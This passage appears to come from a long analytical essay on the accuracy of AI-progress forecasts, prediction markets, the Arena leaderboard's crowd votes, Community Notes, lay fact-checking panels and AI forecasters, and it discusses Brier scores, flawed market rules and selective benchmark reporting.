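| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

These appear to be the chances of a result at least that good or that early. If so, a well-calibrated group should average about 50%, because half of all results should beat its median forecast. Both groups averaged well below that. But all four outcomes depended on the same surge in language models, so their errors are closer to one large mistake than to four separate ones.

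The forecasters weren't pessimistic about technology in general. They expected green hydrogen to be much cheaper by 2024 than it was, and machines to capture at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as they actually did. Across all 38 questions with known answers, individual forecasters failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. The median of a group's forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but still no better than that rule.

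Metaculus has a longer record. In a 2023 review of its own AI questions, it reported a Brier score of 0.207 on yes/no questions, better than the 0.25 earned by always answering 50%. It did better on questions that asked for a number. An earlier analysis, *An examination of Metaculus' resolved AI predictions*, found that forecasters had been overconfident and that events had surprised them in both directions.

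Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, studied 69 settled questions from a tournament that offered prize money. Forecasters had expected too little progress on benchmarks and too much growth in supercomputers and research papers. They also overestimated economic measures, but those errors could have been due to chance. The forecasts looked unbiased when all the questions were pooled because the errors cancelled out.

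The same forecasts were not very precise. About 70% of them beat a forecast that spread its probability evenly over the allowed range, though a Metaculus employee pointed out in the comments that even a perfect forecast for the sum of two dice would beat an even spread only two times in three. The average score was well below the site's norm for numerical questions, but many of the AI questions had closed more than a year before the answer came, which made them harder than usual.

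By 2025 some forecasters' predictions had caught up with AI progress on benchmarks. At the start of that year the website AI Digest surveyed 421 people, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with what happened. Respondents could also give an 80% interval, a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer.

| Question | Value when the survey began | Median forecast | Outcome | Share of 80% intervals containing the outcome |
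|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
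| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% | 73% |

The intervals contained the right answer 77% of the time on average, close to the 80% forecasters were aiming for. They badly underestimated revenue, partly because the survey gave them an OpenAI figure that was months out of date. But Epoch AI calculates that even a correct starting point and the forecasters' more optimistic growth rates would have produced a forecast of only about $19 billion.

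This crowd was unusual in that half of its members expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, yet it still guessed only half of the actual revenue. It also gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its official risk rating for cybersecurity, 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear threats, and 65% for AI acting on its own. OpenAI raised all three. Those forecasts have a Brier score of 0.258, slightly worse than saying 50% each time, although three related questions are weak evidence of accuracy.

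Forecasters again underestimated the pace of AI progress in 2026. The evaluator METR measures the length of software tasks that an AI model can complete with 80% success, based on how many hours they take an expert. The record was 1.5 hours on April 20, when the Forecasting Research Institute opened its survey *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The median expert predicted that it would reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On May 8, METR put a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes, which meant that 84% of the predicted increase had happened in 18 days.

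These records suggest that forecasts of what AI models will be able to do have usually been too low, so someone reading a market price on a company's technical promise could reasonably adjust it upwards. It is unclear by how much, because the error was huge in the 2022 tournament and close to zero on several benchmarks in 2025. Past forecasts of how much the public would care were too high. The AI Futures Project has launched another survey of the same kind, described in *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. Its results will add to the record when the year ends.

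### Two Millennium problems in one autumn

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for solving each of seven "Millennium Prize Problems". By the end of August 2026, one had an accepted solution. On September 8, OpenAI announced that an internal model had proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, sometimes "blow up", meaning that a fluid's speed becomes infinite. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* describes the problem as the second Millennium problem solved. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with the company's model Claude.

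A year earlier, hardly anyone had expected this so soon. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a regular survey called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). In *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts estimated the chance that AI would solve, or "substantially assist" in solving, a Millennium problem. Their median estimate was 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Superforecasters and the public gave similar answers.

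Manifold's traders, who bet play money, were a little bolder. In July 2025, the market *Will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem before 2030?* had 173 traders and a price of 31%. On Metaculus, the user isinlor asked in 2020 whether AI would solve the next Millennium problem. Forecasters gave this a 38% chance in November 2025. At that time, 61 people on the site predicted that the next solution by anyone would come in September 2031.

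The experts' 10% is roughly what a forecaster would estimate without considering AI, because one solution in 25 years implies a chance of about 9% that somebody will find another between September 2025 and the end of 2027. Many of the LEAP experts who gave low estimates cited this history. Those who gave high ones often cited a January 2025 statement by the head of Google DeepMind that his company was "close to solving" one of the problems and might need a year or a year and a half. His timing was nearly right, although a different company found the solution. In June 2025 the president of the Clay Institute said that AI was very far from contributing anything serious.

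Forecasts for the Riemann hypothesis were further off. In November 2025, the median forecast from 21 Metaculus users was that a proof would come in December 2059. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the median had moved to the 2040s by July 2026 and to about 2035 just before the announcement. It had moved more than 20 years earlier in twelve months but was still about nine years too late. As Mowshowitz notes, many Metaculus users don't update their forecasts, so an active trader would probably have given an earlier date, but not one close to 2026.

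The proof then moved a market on a different problem, P versus NP, which is the question of whether a computer that can quickly check solutions to a problem can always find them quickly too. Mowshowitz quotes a post reporting that the real-money price of somebody settling the question before 2028 had risen from 5% to over 50% in about a week.

Going from 5% to 50% is a large move for one piece of news. To justify it, traders would have to think the Riemann proof 19 times as likely if P versus NP is solved before 2028 as if it isn't. That is possible, since they had thought the proof very unlikely. Mowshowitz called the jump an overreaction, but he also thought the old price had been too low and the prices for 2029 and later still were. He hadn't known the market existed until he saw the post. The episode is consistent with a market that few people had watched until something dramatic happened.

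### Right price, wrong question

Some of these forecasts will count as successes because of how the questions were worded. In April 2026, the 38 traders in Manifold's *OpenAI discovers the first proof of the Riemann Hypothesis before 2027?* put the chance at 3%. Anthropic's mathematician found the first proof, so the answer is no, and 3% earns a nearly perfect Brier score of 0.0009. A trader who thought AI was decades away from such a proof would score just as well as one who expected one soon and guessed the right company.

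Kalshi's market on the next Millennium Prize has the opposite problem, because a trader could foresee the breakthroughs and still lose. It pays only if the Clay Institute officially awards a prize for a positive proof, not a disproof, according to Solflare's *When will the next Millennium Prize be awarded?* OpenAI showed that the Navier–Stokes equations break down, which a trader could argue is a disproof. Several LEAP experts also pointed out that the institute waits at least two years after a solution is published before awarding a prize. Octagon AI's history of the market shows the price dropping from 40% in early February 2026 to 15% in April. That may well have been too high for a contract with a deadline in the next couple of years, but it would have badly misled anyone who read it as the chance of a mathematical breakthrough.

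The two-year wait also makes the LEAP forecast hard to interpret. Some experts thought the wait ruled out a "yes" by 2027 almost regardless of what AI could do, while others thought any useful contribution to a proof would count. Their 10% forecast therefore reflects how they read the rules as well as what they expected AI to achieve in mathematics.

Small markets often go uncorrected when their rules are faulty. Three examples from Manifold:

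- Manifold's *Will an unsolved millenium prize problem be solved by AI* had 86 traders and a price of 24%. Its title gave a deadline of the end of 2028, but as one user noticed, the market was due to close a year earlier. Another asked how much human help would be allowed.
- Manifold's *Will a Human or AI model solve the Riemann hypothesis by 2028?* had 16 traders in February 2026, who put "No proof" at 75%. Under the rules, the market would be cancelled if there was no proof. Somebody who bought "No proof" could therefore lose her money or get it back, but never win.
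- In April 2026, the 24 traders in Manifold's *Will AI solve one of 129 major mathematical conjectures before year X?* gave a 68% chance for "before 2032" and 66% for "before 2033". The later deadline can't be less likely, because anything that happens before 2032 also happens before 2033.

More traders don't guarantee a sensible question either. Manifold's *Will an AI model write the proof to the Riemann Hypothesis* had 178 traders and a deadline at the end of 2025. Under its rules, the market would have resolved YES even if a human had found the proof and an AI model had only copied it out on request.

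Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024), another question about the Millennium problems, requires that the proof appear in a peer-reviewed journal and that the AI system work independently. In June 2026, 17 forecasters gave a median date of December 2035. The Riemann proof may not count because Alpöge guided Claude through much of it, and the Navier–Stokes proof can't count until a journal publishes it. These conditions prevent arguments, but they may also leave the question open after the biggest AI news of the year.

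Question wording causes the most trouble for AGI, where three forecasts that seem to contradict each other are about different things. In the 2022 tournament, one question depended on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists (superforecasters gave this a 1% chance, experts 9%). LEAP's version depends on whether more than half of its own panel will agree that AGI exists, and the median expert gives that an 80% chance of happening by 2100, most likely around 2050. Kalshi's traders gave OpenAI a 40% chance of achieving AGI before 2030.

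### Benchmarks that move

Questions about benchmarks are less safe than their numerical answers make them look, because the benchmark may change before the question resolves. In July 2025 the maintainers of OSWorld changed most of its tasks, so anyone who had forecast a score in January was predicting the result of a version that did not exist yet. About 10% of the tasks also use live data from the web. Similarly, OpenAI removed persuasion from its list of risk categories in April 2025, so the survey question about it had no answer.

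Results also depend on who runs the test. OpenAI reported a score of about 25% on FrontierMath when it released o3, but Epoch AI's own best result for the model was 18.7%. The survey gave forecasters OpenAI's figure as the starting point and used Epoch AI's figure as the outcome, which made progress look slower than it was. The final RE-Bench score came from Google's Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks. Epoch AI thinks rival models might have scored higher if someone had tested them.

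Benchmarks also have ceilings. Some people forecast RE-Bench scores above 1.82, roughly the highest score theoretically possible. A test near its ceiling no longer distinguishes between good models, so forecasters have to guess when progress will flatten out. They expected scores on SWE-bench Verified to approach 90%, but the best model reached about 81%.

New models can also appear after a question is written. Kalshi's traders bet on named models, and in July, September and October 2026 a model that wasn't on the list finished first, so every contract for those months settled at "no". People had traded about $2 million on them. Polymarket avoided this problem because its traders bet on companies. The two platforms also checked the leaderboard two hours apart on the same day, so they could name different winners even with identical contracts.

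### Answers that already exist

Unlike in most forecasting, someone at a company often already knows the answer to a question about AI. Alpöge's timeline, as summarised by Mowshowitz, dates the last step of the Riemann work to November 16, four days before the announcement. During those four days, Metaculus forecasters were still estimating the date of an event that had already happened.

The Navier–Stokes proof came even faster. OpenAI says it started work on September 1, after hearing rumours that two Millennium problems had been solved, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *AI May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize*. It announced the proof a week later. A mathematician who had heard the same rumours knew far more than any crowd of outsiders, but a market price could have reflected that knowledge only if such people had traded, which would have raised the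 problems of insider trading.

Companies also decide what to publish. In the 2025 survey, several people gave low forecasts for Cybench because they thought AI companies would hide high hacking scores to avoid scrutiny. The scores came out anyway and were 20 points above the median forecast. OpenAI assigns its own risk ratings, so a market on them is a bet on what the company will say about itself. This seriously weakens any scheme that uses prices to check safety claims, because the company making the claim also controls the answer.

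### Niche against prominent

Nobody seems to have measured whether forecasts are worse on niche AI questions than on prominent ones. Prieto came closest, finding no correlation between how accurate the forecasts on a question were and how many people had made them. But his questions had between 25 and 100 forecasters each, a range where he suspects extra people add very little, so his result doesn't cover questions with three forecasters or none.

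The 2026 surprises don't help much in judging whether larger crowds forecast better. The 173 Manifold traders on the Millennium problems were less wrong than the 21 Metaculus forecasters on the Riemann hypothesis. But a solution to any one of six problems was always more likely than a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in particular, so the comparison doesn't show whether crowd size mattered.

The Arena markets would allow a fairer test. Three Polymarket markets covered Arena's rankings at the end of January 2026, with $29.0 million, $1.1 million and $144,000 traded. A researcher could collect the best offers to buy and sell in each market 7 and 30 days before the end, take the midpoint, and compute Brier scores. Third place probably changes more often than first, so she would also need to score a simple rule, such as predicting that the current ranking will stay the same, and compare how far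 each market beat it.

Even then, 15 months of data would give her only about 15 independent comparisons, because the contracts within a month all depend on the same ranking. If the gap between the headline market's score and the niche market's typically varied by 0.1 from month to month, she could reliably detect only an average gap of about 0.07 or more, which is large for a Brier score. Weekly markets would provide more data, but they would still be about a leaderboard that anyone can look up. Traders betting on a model's safety test would have no such page to consult.

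## How well do crowds judge AI outputs without a market?

The Arena leaderboard, which is used to settle many AI contracts, is based on votes from a crowd that bets nothing. Anyone can type a question on the website, formerly called Chatbot Arena, and get answers from two AI models, which the platform chooses and labels only A and B. The visitor then picks a winner, declares a tie or selects "both are bad", and learns the models' names only after voting, as *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes.

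Arena turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 method for ranking competitors from contests between pairs. If two models have ratings R_A and R_B, the chance that a voter prefers A is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

A computer calculates the ratings that best fit all the votes. A 100-point lead means a 64% chance of winning, and a 400-point lead means about a 91% chance. The ratings also predict results between models that voters have never compared directly. If A leads B by 100 points and B leads C by 100, A should beat C 76% of the time. But each model gets only one rating, even if it is excellent at programming and poor at law.

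### Too few votes for small topics

Measuring the win rate between two evenly matched models to within 2 percentage points, or 14 rating points, takes about 2,400 votes at 95% confidence. The margin of error after n votes is 1.96 × √(0.25/n), which equals 0.02 when n = 2,401.

Popular models get that many votes easily. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reported an average of 8,000 votes per model by January 2024. It also sorted users' prompts by subject into 600 topics, the largest of which held only about 1% of the prompts. The table shows a model's 8,000 votes split the same way.

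| Prompts | Votes for the model | Margin on its win rate |
|---|---|---|
| All | 8,000 | 1.1 points |
| Largest topic (1%) | 80 | 11 points |
| A topic with 0.5% | 40 | 15 points |
| Average of 600 topics | 13 | 27 points |

Comparing one pair of models to within 2 points on each of the 600 topics would take 1.44 million votes. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* reported a total of more than 3 million votes, spread over more than 400 public models and 300 private tests. The true margins are probably wider than calculated, because the formula treats every vote as independent. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) notes that Arena's data don't identify voters and that one person may have voted many times.

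A model's overall rating is a poor guide to how well it does on a particular topic. Chiang and colleagues used an AI judge to compare GPT-4 with Llama-2-70b, an open model, on 30 prompts from each of several topics. GPT-4 won 97% of the time on programming games in Python but only 53% on film recommendations. In November 2025 Arena added narrower leaderboards, one for expert-level prompts, which make up 5.5% of the total, and eight for occupational fields, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. One of the eight covers law and government, still a far broader subject than Arizona's election rules.

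Even a precise rating for Arizona election law wouldn't show which answers are false. If both chatbots give the outdated deadline for curing a ballot signature, a visitor who doesn't know the law will probably vote for the one that explains it better instead of pressing "both are bad."

### What people vote for

More votes cancel out random mistakes, but they don't cancel out tastes that most voters share. One such taste is for long answers. In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang added several features of style to the Bradley–Terry model, including headings, bold text and lists. They measured the difference in length as

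(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

and estimated how much it changed A's chance of winning. Length mattered more than any other feature. When they held style constant, the small models GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. Arena later added emojis and emotional tone to the list of features, as LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* explains. The correction is imperfect, as Li and colleagues acknowledge, because a step-by-step explanation can make an answer both longer and better.

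Voters' preference for citations is more worrying if votes are meant to catch false claims. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected 12,652 votes on chatbots that search the web and cite their sources. For about 800 conversations, they used an AI model to check whether each cited page supported the claim next to it. Answers with more supporting citations tended to win, with a coefficient of 0.285 in the voting model, but so did answers with more irrelevant citations, at 0.273. The simplest explanation is that many voters noticed the links and didn't open them, but these are correlations, so something else about the answers could explain them.

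Voters still agree with careful judges more often than chance. Chiang and colleagues asked graduate students to judge 160 of Arena's comparisons again, spending three to five minutes on each and checking facts online. The students agreed with the original voters 73% to 83% of the time, and with each other 79% to 90% of the time. Chiang and colleagues attribute most of the gap to voters making mistakes or overlooking factual errors. All 160 comparisons were between GPT-4-Turbo and a clearly weaker model, so agreement on two equally good models would probably be lower. Miroyan and colleagues checked 100 votes and found that experts and users agreed 68% of the time when neither called a tie, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

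The harshest figure comes from Surge AI, which reviewed 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. Surge AI sells data to AI developers, so it has an interest in showing that free votes are poor.

### Picking the best of 27

In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues accused Arena of letting a few large companies test many versions of a model in private and publish only the best score. They counted 27 private versions from Meta leading up to its Llama 4 release. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, an AI company whose models also compete on Arena.

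To see how much luck was involved, they entered two identical copies of a Cohere model. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models in between. Arena replied, correctly, that the margins of error overlapped, so the gap was ordinary noise. But a company that publishes only its best result benefits from this noise. With a margin of about 21 points either way, the best of 27 identical copies would on average score about 21 points above its true rating.

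Arena estimated the advantage at around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said it shrinks to zero as new votes arrive. It added that any company could submit as many versions as Arena had room for, and that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024. The programmer Simon Willison objected that Arena's first response had skipped the main point, that companies could hide their worse scores.

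Arena is right that fresh votes remove the part of the advantage that comes from luck, but they leave the part that comes from choosing the version voters like best. Arena considers such selection a benefit because it helps companies find their best models. That depends on voters preferring the better model, and Meta's Llama 4 entry is a reason to doubt that they do. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena said that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". According to Surge AI, when someone asked the model for the time, it responded with bullet points, bold text and emojis and never gave a simple answer.

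Large companies also receive more of the data. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all Arena data, while 83 open-weight models together received 30%. When they trained a model on a mix with 70% Arena data instead of none, its win rate on a related test called ArenaHard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena objected that ArenaHard uses only 500 fixed prompts and an AI judge, so the experiment doesn't show the same gain among human voters.

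Since September 2025, Arena has marked the score of any model it tested anonymously as "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive after release. It also removes votes from users with statistically odd voting patterns. The April 2026 rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* still let companies test several versions privately, and they require at least 1,000 votes before a model joins the leaderboard. In June 2026 Arena launched a leaderboard for AI agents that also counts what users do, such as downloading a file or asking the agent to try again. Someone who has to use the file is more likely to find out that it is wrong.

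### Notes that both sides accept

Community Notes, on the social network X, uses a crowd to check specific claims. Volunteers write short notes that correct a post or add context, and other volunteers rate each note. An algorithm estimates every rater's viewpoint from past ratings, then favors notes rated helpful by people who usually disagree. Suppose one note gets 12 "helpful" ratings, all from people who nearly always rate alike, and another gets six from each of two opposing camps. The second is much more likely to be shown to everyone under the post.

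This rule makes it hard for one political faction to push a note through by numbers alone, but it can also keep an accurate note hidden because one side dislikes it. The notes that appear seem to be good. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which 97% of a sample of notes about COVID-19 vaccines were entirely accurate, and another in which reposts of misleading posts fell by 46% after a note appeared.

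X never shows most of the notes that people write. Miller and colleagues, who run Community Notes, report that X shows 10.4% of the human-written notes that have reached a verdict or received at least ten ratings. A note needs roughly ten ratings before it can appear, and 54% of undecided notes have fewer. If that share is the same for human-written notes, X shows about 5% of all human-written notes.

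Notes also take time. Since September 2025, X has let outside developers run AI systems that write notes, and it sends these systems lists of posts on which users have requested one. The typical post is three hours old when it enters the longest list and ten hours old when it enters the shortest, which contains the posts with the most requests. Someone then has to write the note, and enough people have to rate it.

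AI systems can propose notes but can't rate them, as *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) sets out. Between September 2025 and September 2026, the number of notes shown each day rose by 86%, although AI writers may not be the only reason. The largest AI writer, which Miller and colleagues built themselves, wrote 52% of the notes shown in June 2026 and used only 22% of the ratings. Among posts with a displayed note, 42% had no human-written proposal.

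*AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) reports an independent comparison that was less favorable to AI. In its field test, X showed 13% of the AI system's notes and 18% of the human ones, but raters rejected 1% of the AI notes as unhelpful, compared with 4% of the human ones. The AI system had to submit its notes later, so they collected fewer ratings, which could explain much of the difference in how many X showed.

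AI writers haven't solved the shortage of attention, because volunteers still supply the ratings. Miller and colleagues' system saves ratings by predicting which posts could earn a visible note and skipping the rest, including posts that too few people are likely to see. On the longest list it skips 83% of posts. This uses volunteers' time sensibly, but it steers the system away from neglected claims. A chatbot's private answer to one Arizona voter could never collect ten ratings, because nobody else sees it.

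### Small crowds against fact-checkers

A platform could instead pick the claims and pay people to rate them. *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (Allen, Arechar and colleagues, 2021) tested this with 207 articles that Facebook's software had flagged for checking. Each of 1,128 Americans recruited online rated the accuracy of 20 articles after reading only the headline and opening sentence. Three professional fact-checkers researched every article.

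The three fact-checkers' ratings had an average correlation of 0.62 with each other. With eight lay raters per article, balanced by politics and told who had published it, the crowd's average rating had a correlation of 0.58 with the fact-checkers' average. With 22 raters, the correlation was 0.66. Comparing these figures with 0.62 makes the crowd look better than it was, because an average of three people's ratings is less noisy than one person's and so easier to match. A fourth fact-checker who agreed with the other three as well as they agreed with each other would have a correlation of about 0.72 with their average, so 22 lay raters came close to matching one professional but fell short.

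The crowd was still good at separating true articles from the rest, with an AUC of 0.86 for 26 raters. The AUC was at least 0.90 on articles where all three fact-checkers agreed, but only 0.74 to 0.78 where they didn't.

A second experiment, Godel, Sanderson and colleagues' *Moderating with the Mob* (2021), found that ordinary people could not identify false news effectively in real time. It used popular new articles from websites known for publishing false stories, according to Sanderson and Tucker's *A Modest Ox* (2021). About 90 Americans and a group of professionals judged each article within three days of publication. The crowd's most common answer matched the professionals' less than 63% of the time, while a single professional matched the others 73% of the time. Limiting the crowd to people who knew a lot about politics raised its match rate only to 64%.

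Sanderson and Tucker suggest three reasons for the different results. Their articles came only from unreliable sites, the articles were too new for anyone to have checked, and people read the whole text instead of the headline. The second reason matters most for niche claims, because few people will have heard anything about, for example, a rule for curing ballot signatures. Many of the Facebook articles were months or years old, so some raters may already have known which stories were false.

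Making the raters do some research helps a lot. In *Searching For or Reviewing Evidence Improves Crowdworkers' Misinformation Judgments*, Resnick, Alfayez and colleagues (2021) combined 368 articles from two experiments and randomly assigned lay raters to three groups. The first group only read the article. The second also searched for evidence and pasted in a link to the best they found. The third reviewed links the second group had found.

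Both kinds of research reduced the disagreement between liberals and conservatives, and searching brought ratings closest to those of professional journalists. A panel of at least 16 people who had searched predicted one journalist's ratings better than a panel of three other journalists did. This test is fairer than Allen and colleagues' because both panels had to predict the same journalist's ratings. Some of the gain may come from who took part. More recruits dropped out or failed the instructions quiz when the task included a search, so those who stayed may have been more careful.

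### Outvoting the expert

Votes avoid two of the problems that make niche markets expensive. A rater doesn't need anybody to take the other side of a bet, and a platform can publish the average rating even without an official check. Resnick and colleagues typically collected all 54 ratings of an article within a day.

But a rater earns the same whether she reads the statute or guesses. A sponsor can demand a link, as Resnick and colleagues did, but can't easily tell whether the rater has understood it. Majority voting also magnifies whatever most people believe. If 17 people vote independently on a claim and each has a 60% chance of being right, the majority will be right 80% of the time, or 98% with 101 voters. If most websites still give the old Arizona deadline and each voter's chance of being right falls to 40%, those figures become 20% and 2%.

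It would help if people exchanged evidence before giving their final ratings, as the discussion groups in SCORE did. Community Notes has a similar advantage, because one person who knows the law can write a note linking to it, and the raters only have to read the note. Both methods still need enough people to look at the question.

After Allen and colleagues published their results, one of them said he was less concerned about zealots swamping the system than about a "classic public goods problem": "why should users bother to invest the time and effort to give ratings?" (*Experiment shows groups of laypeople reliably rate stories as effectively as fact-checkers*, 2021). Arena gets around this by offering free use of chatbots, but its users choose the questions. Someone who wants votes on 10,000 dull claims will have to assign them to people and pay for their time.

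A crowd panel could cost nearly as much as hiring experts. If 16 people each spend ten minutes on a claim at $15 an hour, the panel costs $40, compared with $50 for the election lawyer. Over 10,000 claims, the sponsor would spend $400,000 instead of $500,000 and get less reliable answers. A crowd is better value when no single expert can settle a claim in ten minutes, or when the public wouldn't trust one expert's verdict.

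The subsidised market also pays more to the person who corrects an error. In its cheaper version, with b at $13.60, an Arizona election official who noticed the false deadline would earn $29 for correcting it. As one of 16 raters, she would earn $2.50, and the other 15 could outvote her.

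## Can AI forecasters supply the missing attention?

An AI system that can search the web and read a statute might check a claim for about a dollar, compared with $40 for a panel of 16 people and $50 for a lawyer. Alexander (2026) makes a similar argument about forecasts in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. A team of superforecasters takes weeks to hire and costs thousands of dollars for one question, and prediction markets cover only a small sample of questions of general interest, but an AI forecaster will take any question immediately.

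The cost of an AI forecast depends on the model and on how much it reads. The AI judge that settles questions for UMA costs about half a cent per question, but a careful forecast takes more work. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built at the investment firm Bridgewater that runs ten separate agents on each question. Each agent chooses its own searches, and a supervisor agent then looks up the points they disagree on. If the whole process cost $1 per question, forecasts on 10,000 questions would cost $10,000.

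Cheap research could also bring traders into very thin markets. In the cheaper version of the subsidised market, with b at $13.60, the average reward for checking a chatbot's answer is about $5. An AI trader would make a profit of $4 from this if its research always found the truth. The table also shows the average profit for less reliable AI traders, based on the two imaginary AI judges from earlier, which were each right 90% of the time.

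| AI trader | Average earnings per claim, before $1 of research |
|---|---|
| Always finds the truth | $4.99 |
| Errs equally often on true and false answers | $2.31 |
| Accepts half of the chatbot's false answers | $1.08 |

The third trader barely breaks even, although it is right as often as the second. These earnings also assume that the AI trades first. A later trader running the same model would probably find that the price already matched its forecast.

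### Almost level with the professionals

AI forecasters have improved quickly. The main benchmark is ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs. Half of its questions come from data series such as share prices, and the other half from forecasting platforms such as Polymarket and Metaculus. The institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* put superforecasters 0.017 Brier points ahead of the best AI systems, a lead equal to about a year of AI progress. It estimated that the systems would catch up in November 2026.

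AI forecasters seem to have matched superforecasters by July. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. One, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median on the platform questions. But the institute last collected human forecasts in 2024, so it compared people and machines on different questions and adjusted statistically for difficulty. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that those superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although teams usually do better. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, but the objection is reasonable.

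In a more recent comparison, Metaculus gives a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots the same questions at the same time. For yes/no questions, it takes the median of each team's answers. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) lists the bot team's average scores against the professionals.

| Tournament | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
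| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

On a yes/no question, the score is 100 times the logarithm of the ratio of the bots' probability for the actual outcome to the professionals'. A score of zero means the teams did equally well, −20 means the bots gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did, and −0.3 is a difference too small to matter.

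The spring result came from only 99 shared questions, and its 95% confidence interval ran from −4.9 to 2.4, so the professionals could still have a modest lead. Metaculus found that nine of the ten professionals individually beat every bot in spring, and Wilson reports that four of the ten still did in summer. De Neufville (2026), who works with one of the competing companies, reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that AI agents held five of the top ten places in a separate contest open to everyone in August.

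### Copying the price

For each question from a forecasting platform, ForecastBench gives participants the platform's own price or crowd forecast from ten days before their answers are due. A model can score well by repeating that number, a weakness that matters a great deal for niche questions. Good Judgment points out that the forecasts of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it had been shown.

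In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) examined 423,396 ForecastBench forecasts on settled platform questions to see which forecasters were more accurate than the price. ForecastBench reports a "Brier Index", which is 100 × (1 − √Brier score), so higher is better and always forecasting 50% scores 50. The table shows the figures converted back to Brier scores.

| Forecaster | Brier Index | Brier score |
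|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 50.0 | 0.250 |
| ForecastBench's baseline models, no price shown | 51.5 | 0.235 |
| The same models, price shown | 68.1 | 0.102 |
| Copying the price exactly | 70.9 | 0.085 |
| Superforecasters' median (2024) | 75.6 | 0.060 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 | 0.055 |

The baseline models had almost no forecasting skill without the market price, and with it they still did worse than copying it would have. Of 527 entries with enough settled questions, 442 did significantly worse than the market, and none did significantly better once Dominus allowed for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. Each beat the market when tested on its own, which is a fair test because other people had singled them out before the analysis.

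The count of 442 is a little harsh on the forecasters. ForecastBench scores them against the price on the day forecasts are due, which is more accurate than the older price in the prompt. A forecaster who copied the older price would have lost by about 0.008 Brier points. But the result is similar when the older price is the benchmark, since 204 of the leaderboard's 273 entries scored no better than they would have by copying it.

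Dominus says a forecast close to the price doesn't prove copying. Half the questions had prices within five percentage points of 0 or 100%, where any sensible forecaster would mostly agree with the market. The superforecasters had seen the prices too, and one wrote that the current price of 36% was "about right".

A second analysis, Vaticinus Research's *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), measured how much a model's forecast improves a prediction that already uses the market price. It found a gain of about 0.001 nats (units of information on a natural-log scale) per question, with no improvement between 2024 and 2026. Superforecasters added about 0.09 nats, though that figure comes from a single round of questions.

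These units convert into money because a trader's average profit from Hanson's market maker is b times the information she adds. With b at $136, a typical model in that study would earn about 14 cents per question and a superforecaster about $12. AI systems that did their own research seemed to add somewhat more information than the plain models, but Vaticinus Research, whose authors build forecasting systems, calls that evidence fragile.

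### Forecasts with nothing to copy

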